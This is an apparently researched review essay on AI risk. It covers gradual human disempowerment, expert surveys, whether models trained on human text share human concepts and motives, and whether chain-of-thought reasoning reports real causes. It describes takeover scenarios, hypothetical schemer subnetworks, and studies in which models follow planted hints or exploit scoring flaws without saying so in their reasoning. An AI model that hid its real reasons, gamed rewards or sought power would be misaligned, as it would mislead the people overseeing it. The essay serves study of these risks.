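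Culture has depended on people too. Ideologies that ruined the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities, but one that AI systems write, recommend and pass on to one another could survive no matter how much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

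States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave governments a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and defended by machines has much less reason to do either.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could go unnoticed for a long time because growth and living standards would look excellent.

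A gradual loss of power might be permanent for much the same reason as a sudden one. Past regimes relied on people to collect taxes and fire guns, and could fall when enough of them refused. Automation removes that check whether or not anyone intends it to. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on AI doesn't necessarily disempower people. A country with almost no human workers might still have a parliament that could tax the machines' owners or shut a system down. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why such powers might decay, but their case that those powers could never be rebuilt is weaker.

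Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes a similar outcome in "The Silent Consensus" (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional adapted from a Harvard lecture. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human competitor, even those that use AI. Its managers only slow it down, so they have a powerful incentive to stop managing. If this happens throughout the economy, people will give up control of it through decisions that each made sense. This could happen without any AI rebelling or any owner wanting the result, even if researchers made extraordinary progress on alignment. At best, people would live very comfortably in an economy they couldn't control.

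The "silent consensus" of the title is the belief that this future is inevitable or that no robust alternative is imaginable. Ball thinks this belief is common but mostly unspoken. He rejects it, but concedes that it is hard to describe how people would stay in charge alongside much more intelligent machines. He answers the objection that nobody controls the world now by arguing that humans collectively still have primacy over it, since no other species seriously competes with them for resources.

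The handover has already begun in some places. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the L.A. Times for its article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. AI managers with recognisably human motives could displace people just as quickly as those with alien motives.

### Rivals, factories and time to adapt

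If several AI systems are about equally strong, none will have a decisive strategic advantage. They might keep one another in check, or help people catch those that misbehave. This considerably weakens the case for a singleton. It weakens Carlsmith's argument less, because his fifth premise adds up the power that many systems take. It doesn't weaken the case for the slow route, in which competition drives people out. Rival AI systems might also prefer to bargain with one another and exclude people. People could play them off against each other only while they still had something to offer.

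Other critics doubt that software could do so much in the physical world. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that biological designs usually fail when someone tries to make them, which is why developing drugs is so hard. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that a clever enough AI could trick people into doing the physical work. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that it could use an automated laboratory. These replies show that physical obstacles might not be decisive, but not that they are small. The obstacles protect people most while AI still depends on human labor, because a system that turned against its workforce too early would soon lose its electricity. That protection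 fades on the slow route, where people build the robots themselves because doing so is profitable.

According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), slow scenarios assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Chip factories need skilled workers, reliable power and functioning courts, so a society in serious decline might be unable to keep improving its AI. This objection is strongest against absolute disempowerment, because society need not decline if people lose influence while growing richer.

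People may also adapt, as they have to every earlier technology. One of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting the fourth premise is that he expects a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people before a large one. But he is pessimistic about international coordination, and expects less careful developers to go ahead anyway and put pressure on the rest. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but AI could take over the complex ones too. They add that the usual defences weaken together, since companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby against laws that protect jobs.

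Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of doom can't be tested, as scientific claims must be. Her objection is fair when the predictions are vague. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers would live to see whether his claims were right, but by the time anyone could confirm the last two, it would be too late to act on the result.

### What researchers expect

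*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

- **Future AI advances cause it:** 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.
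- **Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it:** 661 people answered, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.
- **Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years:** 655 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The second result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. None of the questions separates extinction from disempowerment, so the survey doesn't show how likely researchers think it is that people will survive but lose power.

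Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey. When Müller and Bostrom polled the field for *Superintelligence*, they warned in their invitation, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody replied. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that their respondents were unusual and found none that would change the results much. But who answers can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question before the event began.

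Expertise in AI also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take about 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. By September 2026, the L.A. Times reported, people were already using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

Support for slowing AI may have grown since 2023, when about 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In a newer survey of AI researchers, described in Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so the size of any change is uncertain.

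The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, for forecasts that it can later score. In a 2026 round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. According to a Bloomberg article on the Greek site Insider.gr, the median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years. Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid AI progress. Because the question was about deaths, it did not cover a future in which people lived comfortably but could no longer decide anything.

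## 2022 to 2024: the reply that AI trained on human writing is not alien

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people were talking to a machine that could discuss rent, jealousy and football. The older argument about alien minds had mostly concerned imagined machines whose programmers wrote down a goal, such as calculating pi. ChatGPT got most of its abilities from learning to predict human text, and nobody wrote a goal into it in that way.

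A network predicts text better if it models concepts, plans and characters as well as which words tend to follow which. Suppose a letter begins, "I have paid my rent on time for six years, so I was surprised to find". To predict the rest, it helps to have a concept of rent, some idea of what the tenant wants from the landlord, and a sense of whether the tenant is timid or furious. Training strengthens whatever improves prediction, including these abilities. This gave a new reply to people who doubted the argument for alien minds, which was that a mind formed from human writing should resemble the minds of the people who wrote it.

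### Made from human thought

Carlsmith's essay "Gentleness and the Artificial Other" (2024) considered how people should treat AI if it becomes something like a second advanced species. One commenter replied that AI is not alien at all, because developers train it on human thoughts. The commenter argued that a truly alien mind would need its own evolutionary history and culture. Language models have neither, so the commenter expected future systems to be much closer to digital copies of human minds than to extraterrestrials.

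Others objected that text only expresses thought, and that most thoughts are never written down. The commenter replied that people also learn from one another through language, and that a network can infer thoughts from words much as it infers three-dimensional shapes from flat photographs. This seems a good answer about concepts but a less convincing one about motives, since a model can learn to describe hunger or love for a child without having the needs that gave rise to them. The commenter didn't claim that human-like AI would be safe, and pointed out that an AI could be perfectly human and more dangerous than Hitler.

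Quintin Pope made the reply more technical in "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" (2023), a response to a podcast interview. Yudkowsky had pictured humans as a tiny circle on a vast map of possible minds. Pope answered that the minds people can build cover very little of that map and are closer to humans than its size suggests. He also expected a network's data to matter more than the details of its design, because the design is much simpler. The code that trains a language model might fill a few hundred pages, while its training text would fill millions of books.

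Pope also rejected an analogy with evolution. According to the analogy, natural selection favoured people who left descendants but produced people who love ice cream and use contraception, so training an AI might also produce desires its makers didn't intend. Pope replied that evolution shaped the brain's system of rewards, and each person then learned from their own experience. People learn to want ice cream by eating it and enjoying it, so their desire matches what their own learning rewarded. This weakens the analogy, but training can still produce unintended goals, as it did in the agent that ignored the coin.

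In "AI is easy to control" (2023), Nora Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They pointed out that most children grow up with roughly the values of the people around them, even though parents cannot inspect and adjust every connection in a child's brain, as developers can in a network. Because moral judgements appear throughout human writing, they also expected a model to learn them early, before it was capable enough to deceive anyone. A model that already cared about people would have little reason to start deceiving them. The argument is weakest where it moves from a model learning what people value to the model sharing those values, since a con artist can know what people value without sharing their values.

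The claim that AI isn't alien may mean that it shares human concepts, that it shares human motives, or that people can read its thoughts. Training on human text is a reason to expect all three to some degree, but most of the evidence is about concepts.

### Do different networks form the same concepts?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with thousands of dimensions. Two networks represent the world similarly if they place the same things near one another, even if one map is rotated relative to the other.

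Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a network trained on either might learn about the world that produces them. Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which limits how much they can differ.

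The test of this idea used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision network processed only the pictures, and a language model only the captions. Each picture's ten nearest neighbours on the vision network's map were then compared with its caption's ten nearest neighbours on the language model's map. Three matches out of ten would give a score of 0.3. Language models that predicted text better agreed more closely with the vision networks. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, the more capable ones resembled one another more.

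Agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, though chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also warned that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

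If the hypothesis were fully true, it would support more than the reply about human data, because any capable mind that studied this world would arrive at much the same concepts, even if it had never read human writing. Later tests have supported a much weaker version of the hypothesis.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike than they are. Some measures of similarity rise with the length of the lists of numbers being compared, even when the lists are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, measured how much similarity remained, and counted only similarity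 above what shuffling could produce.

Across 204 pairs of networks, the correction removed most of the evidence that the maps as a whole were converging. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

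In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that even the agreement between vision and language networks about neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have few other cars near it, so both networks match it with the same ones. With millions of pictures, the vision network might match it with a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make of car. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on similarly large collections, so the drop wasn't simply a flaw in the measure.

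When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between vision and language held steady. The networks agree on broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that survived Gröger's correction was probably of this broad kind. Newer language models didn't continue the original trend either. They kept improving on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but their agreement with vision networks levelled off. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports some shared links beyond nearest neighbours, but doesn't establish that those links increase with a model's size.

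Language models can also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained networks with random connections and 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the resemblance therefore comes from the models' shared design. The trained models represented their inputs in similar ways but reasoned differently, much as different mammals detect edges with similar brain cells but respond differently to what they see.

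### Comparing models with people

Agreement between two networks doesn't show that either agrees with people. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people directly. Psychologists had already shown people three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. After quality checks, they had 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 everyday objects. Du and colleagues gave the same trios to ChatGPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs.

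They then looked for a small set of properties that would explain each set of choices, such as being related to food or to animals. They settled on 66 for each model, to match the 66 already known for people. By a loose standard, people and both models shared 38 properties. By a stricter standard, 31 of ChatGPT's properties and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one.

The mismatches were not very alien. People sometimes grouped objects because they were red, white or black, and neither model had a property for any of those colours, although Gemini was given the pictures. The models made finer distinctions elsewhere, with a separate property for vegetables where people had a general one for food. Both models are now several generations old, and the test covered only physical objects, not concepts such as consent or harm, which matter more for whether an AI would treat people well.

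Other comparisons fit the same pattern. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from language models. The models' ratings were closest to people's on properties that don't depend on the senses or the body, and furthest on properties to do with movement. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that a language model's internal representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices well, though not as well as the agreement between people would allow.

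Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave the odd-one-out task to an image classifier trained to name the contents of photographs, without any prose. The classifier relied much more on how things look than people did, who judged mostly by what things are or what they are for. This suggests that human writing makes a network's concepts more human, though the classifier differed from a language model in many other ways.

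### Patterns that people cannot see

Two minds can sort things into the same categories using different cues. In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made changes to photographs that were too small for people to notice but led an image classifier to put each one in a randomly chosen category. They then relabelled each photograph with that category. To a person the labels made no sense, with pictures of dogs labelled as ships.

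A new network that learned only from this collection still identified about 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The faint patterns must therefore be real clues to what a photograph shows, although people can't see them. The first classifier had relied on those clues, and nobody could have known this from its correct answers.

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If the same mental state occurs when someone sees a horse and when they see a cow on a dark night, it isn't obvious whether the state means "horse" or "horse or badly lit cow". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the problem to the Platonic hypothesis and warns that, without a better test of what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared concept. The evidence up to 2024 supported shared concepts,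 but mainly for broad categories in familiar situations. It didn't show that a model's concepts would still match human ones in situations unlike its training data, where a takeover would presumably occur.

### Characters and what plays them

Even a model with thoroughly human concepts might have no motives of its own. In the essay "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished a language model from the characters it produces. The laws of physics govern a nurse and a murderer alike, but have no motives. Similarly, a model that has learned the regularities of human text can continue a story about either one without having the motives of either. On this view, only the characters want anything, so it is a mistake to ask what the model wants.

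Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar account in "Role play with large language models" (2023). They suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a part without having settled on which one. In the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object, but if the user regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, always consistent with its earlier replies. Its replies read just like a person's, but it never chose an object at the start, as a person would.

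Role play can still do harm. Human writing is full of characters who lie or will do anything to survive, and a chatbot can play one. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that if the chatbot can also send emails or spend money, its victims are harmed just as much even if it is only playing a role. Later work on the persona selection model and on emergent misalignment examines which characters training brings out.

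The best-known image of the opposing view appeared on Twitter in December 2022. It showed a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster represented the network after pretraining, and the mask represented the polite assistant produced by further training. The image is fair in one respect, since the later training is tiny compared with pretraining and doesn't necessarily change everything the network learned before it. But the image also suggests that something behind the assistant has plans of its own. Nothing known in 2024 established that, and on the role-play account there may be nothing behind the assistant except other characters the network can play.

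### Would an imitator take over?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, gave the most careful argument that human data makes for safe behaviour. Their manuscript was already circulating in April 2024. It concerns imitation learners, systems that learn to predict what a person would do in a given situation and then do it. The central argument is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
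2. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. An AI that took total control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
5. So it will probably not do this.

Most of the paper answers six arguments that something inside the imitator could take control of it. One is that an imitator must be able to plan in order to predict people who plan, and that its planning part would soon find that ruling the world is advantageous. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part works out what a person would do to reach a given goal, and people don't plan nearly that thoroughly. It also produces only a plan, so an email it predicts inside the computer doesn't get sent.

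Another argument involves the imitator reading the start of a story about a superintelligent AI and continuing it until the AI takes over. But a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation would describe the takeover only in general terms. That description wouldn't enable the imitator to carry out a real takeover, even if it could act on the internet.

The most troubling possibility is that some part of the network is a schemer, which imitates people only until training is over. Cohen and Hutter point out that the network would also need a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the schemer would only have to approve that part's answers, and they write, "A rock could do that." Training would therefore tend to put the schemer's connections to better use. This is a good reason to doubt that pure imitation would produce schemers, though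 they concede it is not conclusive.

The central argument drew sharper criticism. When Vasco Grilo (2024) posted the paper to a forum, Matthew Barnett replied that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. Grilo answered that most people lose interest in more power once they have enough, so someone with $10 million wouldn't take great risks to reach $10 trillion. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take the $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. He agreed that AI that imitates people was probably safe, but only because he doubted that imitation would make it extremely powerful. Geoffrey Miller added that some people want humanity to die out, so the danger depends heavily on whom the system imitates.

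Barnett's objection seems right, and it matters for the whole reply about human data. Human motives have been fairly safe partly because each person is weak and needs other people. Cohen and Hutter's second premise still holds, since few people would want everyone dead, but it is only a reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction. Disempowerment can still come about gradually, even if AI systems have human motives.

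The conclusion applies to systems trained to imitate human writing, but developers go on to train them by reinforcement. Grilo's post includes the paper's closing warning about systems that learn by reinforcement to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), the same two researchers, Cohen and Hutter, write with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell that all the leading language models are now of this kind. Developers try to keep these models human-like by penalising behaviour that the original text predictor would have given a low probability.

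The penalty depends on how unlikely the behaviour is. If the predictor gives some action a 1% chance, a model that always takes that action incurs a penalty of about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). In a familiar situation, a harmful action may be so improbable that the penalty is large enough to prevent it. But in a situation unlike anything in its data, a sensible predictor gives many actions a reasonable chance, because what a person would do is uncertain, so the model can behave strangely with little penalty. Cohen and colleagues proved that the penalty therefore can't reliably control a sufficiently advanced system. They thought the systems of the time were too weak to fail in exactly this way.

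### Predicting can be harder than writing

In "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023), Yudkowsky disputed the idea that GPTs, OpenAI's language models, are imitators. He argued that predicting everything people write is harder than being a person, so nothing in the task keeps a system's intelligence at the human level.

One of his examples uses a hash, a code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Calculating the hash is quick, but recovering the text from the hash is practically impossible if there are enough possible texts. Suppose someone takes a few seconds to choose eight letters at random, have a computer calculate their hash, and post the hash followed by the letters. A model that reads the post from left to right has to predict the letters from the hash.

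There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible strings of eight letters. A model that can't reverse the hash can do no better than assign them equal probability, but a model that could reverse it would predict the right string with near certainty. Training scores the better prediction more highly, even though no human could make it. The writer didn't have to reverse the hash because they already knew the letters when they wrote it down.

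Real models don't learn to reverse a good hash, partly because a nearly correct method doesn't raise their score, so training has no small improvements to build on. Yudkowsky's other examples are more realistic, such as predicting the results section of a scientific paper. The model has to predict the outcome of an experiment without running it, and every improvement in its understanding of chemistry or medicine slightly raises its score.

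This exposes a gap in Cohen and Hutter's argument. A perfect continuation of the post would look human, yet it would reveal letters that no human could have worked out from the hash. Human-like output can therefore require superhuman ability, which weakens Barnett's reason for thinking that imitators are safe. Yudkowsky also concluded that a system able to do all this would probably not think as people do. That is plausible, because it would be solving problems that no human brain has had to solve. The argument makes it unsafe to infer human motives from human-sounding text, since a system can imitate motives it does not have, but it gives no particular reason to expect hostile ones.

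By the end of 2024, the case that AI shared human motives rested mostly on analogy and on how politely chatbots usually behaved. The case that people could read its reasoning was also incomplete. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting the next word, whether or not a person could follow the steps it took, and all the computation behind each word takes place in the activations. Training on human writing does make it likely that a model that writes out its reasoning will use ordinary language, at least at first. But that writing includes many explanations from people who were mistaken about why they did something, so a model could learn to give fluent explanations of its behavior that aren't true.

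## 2022 to mid-2025: written reasoning and whether it reports the real causes

Developers first had language models write out their reasoning because it improved the answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, began each prompt with a few solved problems. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. An ordinary solved example gives only the answer, 11, but theirs also gave the steps: two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary examples, but after the examples with steps it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

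This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, needed no retraining. It more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of maths word problems, but on single-step problems it barely helped or slightly lowered scores. Scores did not improve when the model wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra computation, or when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. So the content of the text seemed to matter, and it had to come before the answer. Wei and colleagues hoped the text would also help people understand the model's behaviour, though they left open how fully it matched the model's internal computation.

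### Why hard problems need writing

Nearly every leading language model is a transformer, a kind of network that passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the one below. At the top, the model produces one token, which is a word or part of a word, adds it to the text and starts again at the bottom. A layer can do many things at once, but a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many such steps the model can do in a row before it produces a token.

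Suppose a tiny transformer has two layers, each able to do one arithmetic operation, and must start with 7, multiply by 3, subtract 5, multiply by 4 and add 6. The first layer gets 21 and the second gets 16, leaving two operations and no layers to do them. If the model has to answer at this point, it can only guess. If it writes down 16 and reads it back, the first layer gets 64 and the second gets the correct answer, 70. Real models have more layers and do more in each, so they can manage a sum this short without writing anything, but they have the same kind of limit.

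Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a general version of this. Without written steps, a transformer's number of layers limits how many operations it can do one after another. With *T* written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve. The team also trained small transformers on several tasks. On repeated squaring, where each square depends on the last, even shallow networks succeeded with written steps, but without them networks needed many layers or failed altogether. A shallow network could add numbers and keep the remainder without written steps, because the parts of that task can be done in parallel.

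The limit applies to ordinary arithmetic too. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer of reasonable width with any fixed number of layers can't evaluate every arithmetic expression without written steps, because some expressions will be too long. The proof relies on a widely believed but unproved assumption about which problems computers can solve in parallel. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), writing out their reasoning helped language models only on tasks whose steps must be done one after another.

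A model therefore has to write out some of its reasoning when a task is hard enough, but not when the task is easy. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) distinguish this necessity from a mere tendency to think out loud, which a model might lose. Even when a model has to write, the text only needs to be useful to the model, so people may not be able to understand it, and the rest of the reasoning can stay in the activations. How hard a task is also depends on the model, so as models learn to do more without writing, fewer tasks will force them to write.

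### Planting a cause and looking for it

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts to test whether the written reasoning of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reported the real causes of their answers. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Turpin co-wrote, describes two of these biases. In one, the user suggested an answer. In the other, the prompt contained several solved questions whose answer was always "(A)", and the model then tended to choose (A) for a new question and argue for it on other grounds. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the planted biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern in the answers.

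The follow-up illustrates how convincing the false explanations could be. On a question about oil spills, GPT-3.5 reasoned that they usually leave fewer nutrients available, which supported option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it reasoned that oil can break down and leave more nutrients for plants. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. The team read 1,040 answers that went along with one of nine biases. GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggestion in 4% of the cases where it had followed one and never mentioned most of the other biases.

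Chua and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 to reason in the same way whether or not the user suggested an answer. This cut the effect of such suggestions by 86%, and the effect of eight other biases by an average of 37%. But when a bias still changed the model's answer, its explanation mentioned the bias about as rarely as before.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's written reasoning instead of its prompt. If a model relies on that reasoning, damaging it should change the answer. They collected reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions from a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable strengths of its connections. They then cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. On three sets of school science questions, the model's answers with full reasoning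 and with none differed less than 10% of the time. On a set of algebra problems, they differed more than 60% of the time.

In a second test, the team put a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the team changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose a wrong answer, 4.67%, so it had clearly used the written reasoning. But on the easiest science questions, a mistake rarely made any difference.

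The results fit the argument about layers fairly well. Without written reasoning, the model got 28% of the algebra problems right and 96% of the easiest science questions. Across the eight sets, the better it did without reasoning, the less it generally relied on the text. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with dots, which didn't help. Having another model reword the reasoning did little harm, which suggests that the original model wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words.

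Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. The team then had models of different sizes add between two and 16 numbers. Reliance on the text fell as the models grew, and it was lower for easier sums. A larger model can presumably do more of these problems in its activations, so it relies on the text less. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* points out that the finding about size came from a single family of models, so it may not hold for others.

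Ignoring damaged text isn't necessarily a bad sign, however. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* compares Lanham's test to a machine that takes over a person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then leaves them to finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". Someone who says "French" is contradicting the machine's words and telling the truth. Similarly, a model that ignores a planted mistake may be rejecting words that weren't its own and answering truthfully.

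That defence doesn't cover mistakes a model makes by itself. Barez and colleagues describe a model calculating the perimeter of a triangle whose longest side is 13. It first wrote that this side was 16, then added 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change. It got the right answer, which doesn't follow from the steps it wrote.

### Anthropic's six hints

A 2025 Anthropic paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues, "Reasoning models don't always say what they think", tested whether reasoning models were more forthcoming. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They then asked the same questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, another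 model checked whether the first model's chain of thought mentioned the hint.

There were six kinds of hint:

- a user or a Stanford professor favoured an answer
- the model had supposedly given that answer before
- a visual pattern, such as a symbol beside the correct answers in earlier examples, marked it
- data attached to the question listed it as correct
- the code of a grading program showed that it would score
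- a message told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

The table shows how often each model mentioned a hint it had followed. The first two rows come from The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, and the third comes from the technology site TechSpot.

| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 25% | 39% |
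| Potentially harmful kinds | 20% | 29% |
| Unauthorised access only | 41% | 19% |

Both models did better than older models from the same companies that hadn't learned to reason at length. But in most cases a reader of the chain of thought would not have learned what had changed the answer. Claude's explanations averaged 2,064 tokens when they left out the hint and 1,439 when they mentioned it. The Decoder takes this as a sign that the model put effort into misleading people. A more mundane explanation is that arguing for a wrong answer takes more words than saying a professor suggested it.

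The researchers also tried more reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. At first the models mentioned hints more often, but the improvement soon stopped, at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, models could earn points for wrong answers by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They learned to do this, but mentioned it in their written reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases. This is the most worrying result, because training had taught the models to do something their developers would object to, and reading their reasoning would almost never have revealed it.

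The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Young (2026), *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hints they had followed between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of mentions, and the company serving DeepSeek-R1 may have updated it. The choice of judge also affected the results, with one method finding mentions in 69.7% of all cases and another in 82.6%.

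The models Young tested were least likely to acknowledge social pressure. They mentioned their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for an illicitly obtained answer. Signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, according to a rougher keyword count. Users who read only the final answer, as many do, would therefore miss much of what the chain of thought reveals.

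### People's explanations

People also give sincere explanations that leave out the real cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the processes behind their own judgements, and instead explain them from the context and from general beliefs about how such decisions are made. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when researchers asked it how it had added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, it described the carrying method taught in schools and left out a shortcut it had used.

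In 1978 Smith and Miller objected that the psychological studies compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, so they couldn't show what any particular person was able to observe. The hint tests are less open to this objection because researchers can give the same model a question with and without the hint, and it won't remember the first attempt.

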